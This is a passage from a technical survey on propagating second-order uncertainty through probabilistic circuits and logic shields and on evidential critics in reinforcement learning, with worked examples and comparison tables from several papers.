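With m = 0.64 and v = 0.0188, S is about 11.24. Multiplying S by 0.64 and by 0.36 gives the two parameters of the resulting distribution, which is about Beta(7.19, 4.04). The robot now has a probability of 0.64 that the whole corridor is clear, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The parameters still work like counts, but they only express how wide the distribution is, not how many observations were made.

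If the variance is so large that a parameter would fall below its value in the uniform prior, Cerutti and colleagues raise S until the parameter reaches that value, so that the result can still represent a prior plus some evidence.

### When the inputs are not independent

The multiplication above assumed that the two leaves' probabilities are independent. This is doubtful if one camera network judges both halves of the corridor, since fog that makes it unreliable on the left probably does the same on the right. In the extreme case, both leaves share a single unknown probability, and the product has a mean of 0.655 and an exact variance of 0.033. A method that assumes independence would give a mean of 0.64 and a variance of 0.019, so it would report too little uncertainty.

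Correlations also arise inside the circuit, even when the leaves are independent. The probabilities of "burglary" and "no burglary" always add up to 1, so their sum has no variance. An addition rule that assumes independence adds their variances and so treats this sum as uncertain. The same rule gives different variances for X(Y + Z) and XY + XZ, although the two expressions are equal, so the uncertainty of a conclusion would depend on how the compiler arranged the expression.

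The 2022 algorithm deals with this by keeping a covariance for every pair of nodes in the circuit, along with each node's mean. The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For a leaf and its negation, it is minus the variance of the leaf. At an addition, the algorithm sums the covariances over all pairs of inputs, so "burglary" and "no burglary" cancel correctly. At a multiplication of two inputs it uses a first-order approximation:

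var[XY] ≈ E[Y]² var[X] + E[X]² var[Y] + 2 E[X] E[Y] cov[X, Y]

For the two corridor leaves, the approximation gives 0.0186 if they are independent and 0.0372 if they are identical. The exact values are 0.0188 and 0.0331, so the approximation is a little off but captures most of the difference between the two cases.

Covariances matter most in the final division, because a query such as "burglary, given the alarm" divides one output of the circuit by another. The burglary probability appears in both. The approximate variance of the ratio is

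var[X/Y] ≈ (E[X]/E[Y])² × (var[X]/E[X]² + var[Y]/E[Y]² − 2 cov[X, Y]/(E[X] E[Y]))

With the leaves Beta(2, 18) and Beta(2, 8), the answer has a mean of 0.357 and a variance of about 0.047. Ignoring the covariances raises the computed variance to about 0.081. The error grows if we add a step. In Cerutti and colleagues' version, a neighbour called John must hear the alarm and make a phone call. The chance that he hears it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and can't affect the answer. If we treat the numerator and denominator as independent, it doesn't cancel, and the variance rises above 0.10.

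The algorithm computes the fraction's numerator and denominator in one pass by adding a second, "shadow" copy of the nodes that the query affects. This takes more memory because the covariance matrix has a row and a column for every node, but a program can discard a node's entries once it has processed everything that depends on them.

The main alternative, Monte Carlo sampling, draws a random value for every leaf, runs the ordinary circuit, and repeats. This automatically accounts for the correlations inside the circuit. In the 2022 experiments, sampling needed more than 200 repetitions to estimate the uncertainty about as well as the covariance algorithm did in one pass.

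### Subjective logic and Dempster-Shafer theory

Subjective logic, one of two older formalisms that approach the same problem differently, is the source of the belief masses and vacuity that an evidential classifier outputs. For a statement that is either true or false, these become belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability we would assign with no evidence. With the usual base rate of one half, Beta(8, 2) becomes a belief of 0.7, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.2. To recover the mean, we multiply the uncertainty by the base rate and add the result to the belief: 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8.

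Subjective logic and beta distributions represent opinions in equivalent ways but combine them differently. Moment matching with beta distributions preserves both the mean and the variance of the result. Subjective logic preserves the mean but maximizes the variance, on the principle that a reasoner should commit to as little as possible.

Dempster-Shafer theory drops the requirement that the probabilities of exclusive possibilities add up to 1. It distributes belief over *sets* of possibilities, so the robot could put 0.7 on "clear", 0.1 on "blocked" and the remaining 0.2 on "clear or blocked", without favoring either. With two possibilities, this has the same form as an opinion in subjective logic. With more, it can represent beliefs that a single Dirichlet distribution can't, such as "pedestrian or cyclist, but not a post". Philippe Smets developed an efficient way of reasoning with such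 beliefs in 1993, though the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of direct causes a variable has.

### Which methods were well calibrated

A method for carrying uncertainty is useful only if its uncertainty estimates match its errors. Cerutti and colleagues present a comparison of six methods, taken from the 2022 circuits paper, on a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probability depends on its direct causes. The network had nine two-valued variables, with at most one path between any two.

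In a simulation, Cerutti and colleagues drew the network's true probabilities at random, generated 10, 50 or 100 complete observations from them, and used the counts to form a beta distribution for each leaf. They then fixed five of the variables at random values and used each method to estimate the probabilities of the other four. They repeated this 1,000 times, with ten data samples for each of 100 sets of true probabilities. If a method is well calibrated, its 90 per cent intervals contain the true probability about 90 per cent of the time, and the same holds at every other level.

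The table shows the typical error each method made, and the typical error that its own variances predicted. Both are root mean square values.

| Method | Actual error, 10 observations | Predicted error, 10 observations | Actual error, 100 observations | Predicted error, 100 observations | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance algorithm (2022) | 0.151 | 0.147 | 0.054 | 0.057 | Good |
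| Kaplan and Ivanovska's message passing (2018) | 0.151 | 0.147 | 0.054 | 0.057 | Good |
| Monte Carlo, 100 samples | 0.152 | 0.147 | 0.055 | 0.056 | Good |
| Moment matching with independence (2019) | 0.151 | 0.186 | 0.054 | 0.097 | Underconfident |
| Subjective logic | 0.208 | 0.156 | 0.084 | 0.059 | Overconfident |
| Smets's Dempster-Shafer method | 0.154 | 0.087 | 0.060 | 0.026 | Overconfident |

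The first three methods did about equally well. Kaplan and Ivanovska's method also matches means and variances, but it passes messages along the network instead of building a circuit, and it works only on networks like this one, with a single path between any two variables. The covariance algorithm can handle more general circuits.

The 2019 method is an earlier version of moment matching by the same group. Its estimates were as accurate as the best, but it overstated their error, which Cerutti and colleagues attribute to the independence assumption. In the alarm example, this assumption makes the final division count shared uncertainty twice instead of cancelling it. The overstatement grew with more data, from about a quarter with 10 observations to nearly four fifths with 100.

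The survey doesn't explain the two overconfident results. The one for subjective logic is odd, because a method that maximizes variance should tend to overstate uncertainty. The errors in the table suggest that the problem was its estimates rather than its stated uncertainty. Subjective logic predicted about the same error as the well-calibrated methods, but its actual error was around 40 per cent higher with 10 observations and 50 per cent higher with 100. One possible cause is its division rule, which isn't always defined. When it was undefined, the implementation returned total ignorance, with a probability of one half. Smets's method gave estimates nearly as good as the best, but its predicted error was less than 60 per cent of its actual error with 10 observations and less than half with 100. Widening the intervals could perhaps correct the overconfidence of Smets's method, but it wouldn't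 make subjective logic's estimates more accurate.

The better methods can carry uncertainty through a chain of reasoning without distorting it much, at least in small networks. But they were tested with correct rules, complete observations, and leaves whose parameters were actual counts. None of these conditions holds when a camera network supplies the leaves, because training doesn't ensure that the network's evidence behaves like a count. In their tutorial, Cerutti and colleagues also say it is unclear whether theoretical guarantees for the calibration are possible.

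Circuits can also learn to model data directly, without a hand-written rule. Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic circuits that know what they don’t know*, found that such circuits are not robust to inputs unlike their training data, even though their arithmetic is exact. Many researchers had assumed the circuits would be cautious about such inputs. The paper's remedy is based on dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly disabling parts of a model and measuring how much its output varies. The remedy calculates this variation directly, by passing variances through the circuit.

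### Learning the leaves from incomplete records

If every record includes the value of every variable, we can learn the leaves by counting. Suppose we want to learn how often burglaries happen, how often the alarm rings when there is one, and how often it rings when there isn't. Each complete record shows whether there was a burglary and whether the alarm rang, so it adds to the counts for the relevant leaves. The leaves' distributions stay independent of one another.

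Now suppose the alarm rang one night and nobody checked the house. Write r₁ for the probability that the alarm rings during a burglary and r₀ for the probability that it rings otherwise. The probability of this record is

r₁ b + r₀ (1 − b)

This is a sum, so we don't know which count to raise. The posterior becomes a mixture of two cases, burglary and no burglary, and parameters that were independent before become correlated. With uniform priors on all three, this single record gives b and r₁ a correlation of about 0.17, because the more common burglaries are, the more likely it is that a burglar set off the alarm. With more missing values and larger circuits, the number of terms in the exact posterior grows exponentially.

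An agent's own records will often have such gaps. For example, a robot that stops for a shape in the fog and turns back never finds out whether the shape was a pedestrian.

One of the three ways the survey describes of approximating the posterior is Bayesian moment matching, which Rashwan and others introduced in 2016. It processes the records one at a time. After each record, it replaces the mixture with a product of Dirichlet distributions that has the same means and variances. This keeps the calculation manageable but loses the correlations that the record created.

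The other two methods start with expectation-maximization (EM), a standard procedure for incomplete data. EM uses its current parameter estimates to calculate how probable each possible missing value is, re-estimates the parameters with those values weighted by their probabilities, and repeats until the estimates settle. This gives a best estimate of each parameter but no measure of its uncertainty, so both methods then estimate the covariances from how strongly the probability of a record changes with the parameters. If a small change in a parameter would make the records much less probable, the records determine that parameter precisely. The Gaussian approximation does this calculation for the records actually seen. The Fisher information method does it for all the values those records could have had, which presumably explains why it is slow.

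According to the survey, Hougen and others compared the three methods in 2021. Bayesian moment matching and the Fisher information method gave the best approximations when records were both few and incomplete. As the records became more complete, moment matching remained a good choice if the variables were independent. It got worse when the variables were strongly dependent, as expected of a method that discards correlations, while the Fisher information method still gave better estimates. But the Fisher information method was the slowest of the three and the hardest to scale.

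The choice of learning method affects whether the reasoning step can use covariances between leaves. The 2022 algorithm accepts these covariances as input, and the EM-based methods produce them, but Bayesian moment matching does not. Cerutti and colleagues say the field is still far from a coherent picture of which learning method is best.

### Safety rules for an agent

The survey by Cerutti and colleagues reports no reinforcement learning experiments. The closest work on agents is separate research on shields, which are logical components that check an agent's actions against a safety rule. A traditional shield classifies every action as safe or unsafe and rejects the unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) replaces this classification with the probability that an action is safe.

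Their shield is a short program in ProbLog, a logic programming language with probabilities. It contains the policy's proposed probabilities for each action, a set of facts about the scene, and the safety rules. In their driving example, a neural network looks at the camera image and gives a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle in front. One of the rules says that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. The probability that accelerating is safe is therefore 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The shield then adjusts the probability of each action:

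π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

The denominator is the average safety of the original policy, which accelerates with probability 0.5. If all the other actions were perfectly safe, the average would be 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64, and the shield would cut the probability of accelerating to about 0.22. The calculation is differentiable, so training can adjust the policy through the shield. The shield makes a dangerous action less likely but doesn't rule it out, so Yang and colleagues also penalize policies that remain unsafe after shielding.

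The shielded policy is provably never less safe than the original, where "safe" means the probability of safety that the program calculates from its input facts. The proof holds even when those inputs are wrong. If the network assigns a probability of 0.01 to an obstacle when a white trailer is in front of the car, the program calculates that accelerating is 99.1 per cent safe.

The facts in this shield are point probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), a later paper on agents that choose courses of action lasting several steps, also describes logic shields as using point probabilities. A neural network may supply the probability of each basic fact, and the result is one number between 0 and 1. The paper adds that such a program can look several steps ahead only if someone writes the possible future transitions into it, which may be cumbersome.

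A second-order distribution would retain information that these shields lose. If the obstacle's probability is Beta(8, 2), the safety of accelerating is 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.11. If it is Beta(8000, 2000), the safety is still 0.28, but the standard deviation is below 0.004. More training data would be likely to change the safety estimate much only in the first case.

But replacing the 0.8 with a distribution wouldn't by itself change what the agent does. The shield's formula uses only the average safety of each action, and when the facts are independent, that average depends only on their means. The designer would have to add a rule that uses the variance, such as allowing an action only if its safety is very likely to be above 0.6. For the corridor, Beta(7.19, 4.04) gives about a 63 per cent chance that the probability of a clear path is above 0.6. If each half of the corridor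 had a hundred times as many counts, the mean would still be 0.64, but that chance would be over 99 per cent. Under this rule, the robot would stop in the first case and go in the second, while a shield that uses point probabilities would treat them alike.

Most of the parts for such a system exist. An evidential classifier can supply the leaves, and the covariance algorithm uses only sums, products and quotients, so a policy could also be trained through it. Yet in 2022 Cerutti and colleagues knew only of very preliminary attempts to combine evidential networks with evidential circuits. The one they cite, by Cunnington and others, learns logical rules from examples whose labels carry evidential uncertainty, and doesn't control an agent.

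Even a complete system of this kind would depend on the evidence at its leaves. If the classifier has a hundred counts of evidence for open sky and none for a trailer, the obstacle leaf is Beta(1, 101). The calculated probability that accelerating is safe is then 0.991, with a standard deviation of 0.009, and the car would drive on under the robot's threshold of 0.6.

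## How evidence is attached to a policy's value estimates

An evidential classifier at the leaf of a safety rule estimates what is in front of an agent now, but a reinforcement learning agent also has to estimate what its actions will lead to. Several parts of the agent can output evidence, each about something different.

### Four places for evidence

The perception module outputs evidence about what the current frame shows. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes vacuity, a lack of evidence, from dissonance, which is high when a model has plenty of evidence but the evidence conflicts. Here, both measure uncertainty about the scene, not about whether driving on would turn out well.

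Some agents learn a dynamics model that predicts the next state and reward for each action. If the number of states is finite, the agent can count how often each action leads to each state. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) starts from a prior over transitions and rewards and updates it as the agent acts. This evidence comes from real counts, and the uncertainty is about what an action does.

A critic summarizes everything that may follow an action in one number, the predicted future reward or risk. Its uncertainty is about that total and may come from the next step or from one fifty steps later.

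The policy itself outputs a probability for each action. A designer could also replace these probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, but it is unclear what its counts would represent.

The critic, like a logic shield, depends on what the perception module passes to it. If the module misses an obstacle, the critic may use a great deal of evidence about driving through a clear corridor that doesn't apply to the actual scene.

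### Actions have no correct label to count

*Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that models a policy network's uncertainty to guide exploration. A policy that chooses among a few actions often ends in a softmax layer, like a classifier, so an evidential layer could replace it. But the classifier's loss compares its output with the correct class, and an agent is never told the correct action. For example, the reward after a left turn doesn't show whether a right turn would have gone better.

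Suppose we use the action the agent took as the label. A policy that turns left 60 per cent of the time would produce about 60 left turns and 40 right turns in 100 tries, and the counts would give Dir(61, 41). The counts would be the same whether turning left was better than turning right, worse or equally good. If training on these labels made the policy favour left more strongly, the evidence for left would grow faster, with no new information about which turn is better.

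Weighting each action by its reward would tie the counts to outcomes, but the total would then depend on the units of reward. An action that went worse than expected would also need negative evidence, which the definition rules out. Expert demonstrations supply labels, but these measure how consistently experts act. If half the experts pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the case looks ambiguous even though both choices are correct.

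The critic avoids this problem because every step supplies a number to compare with its prediction.

### Evidence for a real number

A Dirichlet distribution covers a list of classes, while a critic predicts a real number. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended evidential learning to this case. They assume that the target y comes from a normal distribution whose mean μ and variance σ² are both unknown, and place a normal-inverse-gamma (NIG) distribution over the two:

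μ ~ N(m, σ²/ν), σ² ~ Γ⁻¹(α, β)

The network outputs four numbers for each quantity it predicts. The first, m, is its best estimate of the mean. (Amini and colleagues call this γ, but γ already stands for the discount factor.) The outputs ν and α act like counts of the observations supporting the mean and the variance, respectively, and β sets the scale of the variance. These α and β are not the Dirichlet and beta parameters of the same names. A smooth activation function keeps ν, α and β positive, and adding 1 to α keeps it above 1, which the variance formulas require.

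The prediction and the two uncertainties follow directly:

prediction: E[μ] = m

aleatory variance: E[σ²] = β/(α − 1)

epistemic variance: Var[μ] = β/(ν(α − 1))

The epistemic variance is the aleatory variance divided by ν, just as the variance of an average of ν measurements is the variance of a single measurement divided by ν. Suppose a delivery robot predicts how many minutes a trip will take. With outputs m = 10, ν = 1, α = 2 and β = 4, both variances are 4. With m = 10, ν = 100, α = 51 and β = 200, the aleatory variance is still 4, but the epistemic variance is 0.04. Trips vary by about two minutes in both cases, but in the second the robot's estimate of the average is uncertain by only about 0.2 minutes.

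Training data contain values of y but never the true μ or σ². So Amini and colleagues average over all the values of μ and σ² that the NIG distribution allows. The result is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal:

p(y) = St(y; m, β(1 + ν)/(να), 2α)

The second argument is the squared scale and the third is the number of degrees of freedom, which makes the tails thinner as it grows. The variance of this distribution is the sum of the aleatory and epistemic variances. The main part of the loss is its negative logarithm:

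L_NLL = ½ ln(π/ν) − α ln Ω + (α + ½) ln((y − m)²ν + Ω) + ln(Γ(α)/Γ(α + ½))

Here Ω is 2β(1 + ν), Γ is the gamma function, and π is the number 3.14159…, not a policy.

The rest of the loss penalises evidence for wrong predictions. For classes, Sensoy and colleagues measured the distance to a distribution with no evidence, but for NIG distributions this distance is undefined. A network also can't reduce its evidence for every wrong answer when there are infinitely many wrong numbers. Amini and colleagues instead multiply the error by the total evidence:

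L_R = |y − m| (2ν + α)

The full loss is L_NLL + λL_R. In experiments, the network was overconfident with λ = 0, and its uncertainty estimates were too high when λ was too large.

If a critic's target is noisy, the error never settles at zero, so the penalty keeps pushing the evidence down however often the agent visits the state. The classifier's penalty did the same to ambiguous frames. Multiplying every reward by a hundred also multiplies the penalty by a hundred, but it only shifts the rest of the loss by a constant once the outputs have adjusted. A λ that suits one game may therefore be much too large or too small for another.

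Amini and colleagues trained a network on a noisy cubic curve for inputs between −4 and 4 and tested it between −6 and 6. The epistemic variance grew outside the training range, as it should. On nine standard datasets, the method's accuracy was competitive with dropout and ensembles, and it took roughly a quarter to a third of the time because it needs only one pass through one network. This speed is a large part of its appeal for robots. Its theoretical basis is weaker, since *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) cites a finding that the loss has a degenerate optimum.

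### One update of an evidential critic

A critic could wait until the end of a task and learn from the total reward. Temporal-difference learning instead updates the prediction after each step, using the critic's own prediction for the next step as part of the target. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use an evidential critic of this kind to decide when a recovery policy should take over from a robot's task policy. It predicts the risk of a future safety violation. The target is

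y = c + (1 − c) γ Q(s′, a′)

where c is 1 if the step caused a violation and 0 if not, and Q(s′, a′) is the predicted risk of the next action, averaged over the actions the policy might choose. After a violation, the target is simply 1. The prediction for the next step comes from a target network, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, which keeps the critic from chasing its own latest output.

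Risk lies between 0 and 1, but a normal distribution is unbounded, so Shithil and Liu move the target y slightly away from 0 and 1 and then convert it to log-odds, z = ln(y/(1 − y)). The critic's four outputs describe z, and the predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. A robot pushes a plug towards a socket without a violation, and the target network estimates a risk of 0.2 for the next step. The target is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or −1.52 in log-odds. Suppose also that the critic's outputs for the push were m = 0, ν = 1, α = 2 and β = 1. These correspond to a predicted risk of 0.5, with an aleatory and an epistemic variance of 1 each. The error of 1.52 is slightly larger than the predicted standard deviation of √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41.

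The loss for this step is a Student-t term of 2.12 plus λ times a penalty of 1.52 × 4 = 6.07. A gradient step lowers m, which brings the predicted risk closer to the target. It also lowers ν and α and raises β, so both variances grow. If later pushes keep producing the same target, m settles near −1.52 and the errors vanish. The loss then falls as ν rises, and the epistemic variance shrinks.

This is the intended behaviour, at least when the targets are independent measurements of a fixed quantity, but a critic's targets are neither independent nor fixed.

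### A target that moves

Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, note that the target in deep reinforcement learning is not fixed and that the training samples are not independent. Both problems occur in a deep Q-network (DQN), a critic that predicts a value for each available action so that the agent can take the highest-valued one. A DQN stores past steps in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it.

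Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning*, list typical settings: the memory holds 100,000 steps, each update draws 32 of them, and the target network changes every 1,000 steps. With one update per step, a stored step enters the loss about 32 times before it leaves the memory. The target network changes 100 times in that period, so most of the 32 targets differ, but they are all based on the same event. A critic that adds evidence each time the step is drawn therefore counts that event about 32 times.

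Akgül and colleagues argue that an evidential critic should become less confident when the environment changes, and that the larger loss would keep the network learning. But a network computes its evidence from the current observation. If the floor under a robot becomes slippery and the observation doesn't show it, the evidence stays as high as before until training on the new outcomes changes the network. The uncertainty may rise after the robot has slipped a few times, which helps it adapt but gives no warning of the first slip.

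### Randomness that depends on the policy

The aleatory part of a critic's uncertainty depends on the policy as well as the environment. *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration* (Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis, 2024) defines the distribution of future reward for a particular policy. Suppose an agent reaches a junction where one path always gives a reward of 5 and the other gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. The expected reward is 5 whichever path it takes. The variance is 12.5 if the agent chooses a path at random, but it falls to 0 if the agent learns to take the first path and rises to 25 if it learns to take the second.

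More data on a fixed policy would not remove the variance of 12.5, so it is aleatory by the definition used for coins and images. But training changes the policy, which can remove the variance or double it even if the environment stays the same. A fall in the critic's aleatory estimate during training therefore doesn't prove that the estimate had included epistemic uncertainty.

### Doubt about later states

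The target in SEVI contains the next state's predicted risk but not the uncertainty of that prediction. The same problem arises for reward. Suppose a robot has driven along a corridor ten thousand times but has gone through the door at the end only twice, and the robot's current policy is to go through. The critic predicts a value of 10 for going through, with an epistemic variance of 9. The corridor gives no reward, and the discount factor is 0.9.

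The value of driving along the corridor is 0.9 times the value of going through the door, so its epistemic variance should be 0.81 times the door's variance of 9, or about 7.3. But the critic computes the corridor's target from its predicted value for the door, and gets 0.9 × 10 = 9 every time. Because the robot has plenty of corridor data, the critic accumulates evidence for this target and its epistemic variance there approaches zero. That low variance reflects only how precisely the critic has learned its own current prediction for the door. A robot that checks its uncertainty in the corridor will therefore find no reason to turn back, and will detect the uncertainty only when it reaches the door.

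The target leaves out aleatory uncertainty in the same way. If going through the door gives a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability, the return from the corridor is random, but the corridor's target is still always 9.

With log-odds, dropping the uncertainty can also bias the prediction. If m is −3, the predicted risk is 0.047. If the epistemic standard deviation is 3, averaging the risk over the plausible values of μ gives about 0.19, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. SEVI's target would propagate 0.047 back.

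Distributional reinforcement learning solves the aleatory half of the problem. It predicts the whole distribution of future reward, Z, and builds the target from the next state's distribution:

Z(s, a) = r + γZ(s′, a′)

The two sides have equal distributions, so the prediction for the corridor includes the gamble behind the door. Doubt about whether the door's distribution is correct still needs separate treatment. According to Stutts and colleagues, Double Uncertain Value Networks (2017) was the first distributional method to separate the two uncertainties and pass both back.

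Malekzadeh and colleagues keep a belief over the parameters of the return distribution and average over it on both sides of the Bellman equation, so uncertainty about the next state affects the target for the current one. The agent picks the action with the highest mean minus variance, where the variance combines epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. In tests on two Atari games and a highway driving simulator, with 10 runs each, it earned more reward than three other methods. But the agent can't tell from the combined variance whether an action is risky or merely unfamiliar.

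Ma and Lee pass doubt back through the reward. Their agent plans with an adjusted reward

r̃ = (1 − P) r + P E

where r is the estimated reward, E is the epistemic uncertainty about a state and action, and P is E divided by its maximum. In one version, E is 1/√N after N visits. With an estimated reward of 0.2 and a maximum uncertainty of 1, an action tried 4 times gets an adjusted reward of 0.35, and one tried 100 times gets 0.19. The agent then calculates values for all states by repeatedly applying the usual value equation, which carries the bonus back through every state that leads to the unfamiliar action. This solves the corridor problem, but it requires a model of the dynamics and a list of states short enough to go through. It also attracts the agent to what it doesn't know. A cautious agent would need the opposite sign.

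*Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) does something similar without a model of the dynamics. Its target for the value estimate includes an uncertainty term for each state and action, computed by a separate estimator. Uncertainty at later steps can then raise the values of earlier states, but the value estimate becomes a mixture of expected reward and uncertainty bonus.

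Akgül and colleagues use the uncertainty of later states when they update the policy. Their method builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes an action more likely if it did better than the critic expected and limits how far each update can change the policy. The difference between how well the action did and the critic's expectation is the advantage. PPO usually estimates it by combining predictions from many later steps, with a weight w that sets how quickly the estimate relies on them. In one version of the method, the rewards are known and the uncertainties of different states are independent, so the variance of the advantage is

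Var[V_t] + ((1 − w)/w)² Σ (γw)^(2k) Var[V_(t+k)]

where V_t is the value of the current state and the sum runs over all later steps k. The policy then trains on the mean advantage plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which encourages the agent to explore.

How much uncertainty about later states contributes depends on the settings. With common values of γ = 0.99 and w = 0.95, and equal variance in every state, later states together contribute about 2 per cent of the total. Akgül and colleagues also tried a second version that multiplies the current state's variance by (1 − w)/(1 + w), or about 0.026, which raises the later states' contribution to about 45 per cent. Both versions use the variances in the advantage but not in the critic's learning targets, so the critic's evidence for the corridor would remain too high.

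### Evidential critics in games

In 2022, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues compared four uncertainty methods in reinforcement learning, including an evidential one. In 2024, Stutts and colleagues added evidence to a distributional DQN and called the result calibrated evidential quantile regression, or CEQR-DQN. It represents the distribution of future reward by its quantiles, the values below which given shares of the outcomes fall. A separate output layer predicts the four NIG parameters for each action, using the version of evidential learning that Hüttel, Rodrigues and Pereira (2023) developed for quantiles in *Deep Evidential Learning for Bayesian Quantile Regression*. Additional loss terms push the predicted intervals to contain 90 per cent of the targets, although Stutts and colleagues acknowledge that the usual guarantee for such intervals may not hold in reinforcement learning.

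To explore, the agent draws a random value for each action from a normal distribution centred on the predicted reward, with a spread that depends on the epistemic uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest draw. An unfamiliar action can therefore be chosen even if its predicted reward is mediocre. The designer can also subtract a multiple of the aleatory uncertainty to discourage actions whose rewards vary widely.

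Stutts and colleagues tested CEQR-DQN on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 25 random seeds. They compared it with UA-DQN, which estimates uncertainty from two auxiliary networks. CEQR-DQN had the higher maximum episode score in Breakout (4,481 against 2,457), Space Invaders (4,677 against 2,231), Seaquest (199 against 95) and Asterix (158 against 95), while UA-DQN was slightly ahead in Freeway (69 against 65). However, a maximum over many episodes is a poor measure of typical play. They also reported that CEQR-DQN learned faster. For these tests, they turned off a setting that repeats the agent's previous action 10 per cent of the time, which removed one source of aleatory uncertainty.

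In August 2026, Rajakrishnan and colleagues used CEQR-DQN's epistemic estimate to choose which steps to store twice in the replay memory. The program stores every step once. After an initial period, it stores a step again if the step's epistemic uncertainty is above a threshold and its reward is positive, so training is more likely to draw that step. The threshold starts at the 99th percentile of the uncertainties recorded so far and decays over time. The program resets the threshold every 50 or 500 steps and adjusts the rate of decay every 5,000.

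The table gives the average cumulative reward and its standard deviation over 10 trials. Higher is better, including for the negative scores.

| Game | UA-DQN | CEQR-DQN | New memory, reset every 50 steps | New memory, reset every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 15.1 ± 1.4 | 34.2 ± 3.8 | 33.7 ± 6.5 | 35.2 ± 6.1 |
| Breakout | 15.2 ± 2.3 | 13.4 ± 4.1 | 22.6 ± 12.2 | 20.0 ± 5.7 |
| Freeway | 56.7 ± 1.7 | 51.3 ± 1.8 | 51.1 ± 1.1 | 50.4 ± 0.9 |
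| Seaquest | 8.0 ± 4.6 | 19.9 ± 4.7 | 28.3 ± 3.1 | 22.4 ± 4.3 |
| Space Invaders | 78.4 ± 4.5 | 222.4 ± 9.8 | 237.6 ± 9.7 | 257.8 ± 15.5 |
| Acrobot | −93.5 ± 65.8 | −110.6 ± 83.2 | −141.1 ± 109.3 | −130.8 ± 92.2 |
| CartPole | 240.2 ± 165.6 | 260.7 ± 100.7 | 290.9 ± 132.7 | 294.4 ± 138.3 |
| FrozenLake | 0.41 ± 0.47 | 0.36 ± 0.35 | 0.20 ± 0.23 | 0.41 ± 0.36 |
| MountainCar | −143.2 ± 34.1 | −172.0 ± 28.1 | −188.2 ± 26.7 | −190.3 ± 21.6 |

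CEQR-DQN is the fairest comparison because it has the same uncertainty estimate but an ordinary memory. The new memory did clearly better in Seaquest and Space Invaders, and probably in Breakout, where the trials varied widely. In Asterix, the difference was much smaller than the spread across trials. In Freeway, both versions did slightly worse than CEQR-DQN, and the older UA-DQN beat all three.

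The differences on the four smaller tasks are mostly noise. In the standard versions of Acrobot and MountainCar, no step earns a positive reward, so the new rule should never store a second copy and the new memory should behave like the old one. Yet the new memory's averages are 16 to 31 points below CEQR-DQN's. Differences of that size can evidently arise by chance or from another detail of the program. The gain of about 30 points in CartPole, where the spread is even larger, is no more convincing.

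Even the clear gains may not come from the uncertainty estimate. The rule copies only steps that earned a reward, and when rewards are rare, training on those steps more often could help by itself. Rajakrishnan and colleagues did not compare their memory with one that copies rewarded steps at random.

### An evidential critic in a changing environment

Akgül and colleagues tested their evidential PPO on two simulated walking robots, in environments that changed during training. In one set of tests, the floor's friction changed every 500,000 steps. In the other, some of the robot's joints lost their strength in increments of 25 per cent until they were paralysed, then regained it. The table shows the average reward near the end of each task across all the environments in the set, with 15 repetitions of each. PFO is a recent variant of PPO for changing conditions.

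| Method | Changing friction | Weakening joints |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,475 | 2,310 |
| PFO | 2,371 | 2,376 |
| Evidential critic, no exploration bonus | 2,790 | 2,881 |
| Evidential critic, bonus mostly from the current state | 3,120 | 3,039 |
| Evidential critic, more weight on later states | 3,053 | 3,074 |

The improvement required almost no extra computing time, but it was not uniform. When two back joints of the four-legged robot weakened, both versions with a bonus did worse than the evidential critic alone, and slightly worse than PFO. Akgül and colleagues also found the method sensitive to the size of the bonus and the strength of the regularisation. For the regularisation, they had replaced Amini and colleagues' penalty with prior distributions over the four NIG outputs.

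Without the bonus, the best method still achieved about half of its gain over PPO in the friction tests and three quarters in the joint tests. Because that version never uses its uncertainty to choose an action, its gain must come from training the critic differently, and need not depend on accurate uncertainty. For example, PPO's loss grows with the square of an error, while the Student-t loss grows only with the logarithm of a large error, so a few extreme targets after a change in the environment disturb the critic less.

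Akgül and colleagues calculate the bonus from the total variance, β/(α − 1) × (1 + 1/ν), which adds the aleatory and epistemic parts, so the bonus doesn't require a correct split either. If the critic assigned all of its epistemic uncertainty to the aleatory part, the total, the bonus and the agent's behaviour would stay the same. Malekzadeh and colleagues warn that an agent drawn to aleatory uncertainty may keep returning to a random state it can never learn to predict. That may not have happened much in these tasks, which have deterministic rewards. Akgül and colleagues say they did not investigate whether their uncertainties were calibrated.

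The game and walking experiments show that evidential critics can learn, and that agents using them often get more reward than agents using the methods they replace. Reward is only an indirect test of the uncertainty estimates, because an agent can benefit from extra exploration, a more robust loss or more practice on rewarded steps even if its epistemic estimate is wrong. A direct test would vary the amount of training data and the noise one at a time, and check whether the epistemic or the aleatory estimate changes in each case.

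## Whether the estimated split tracks the amount of data

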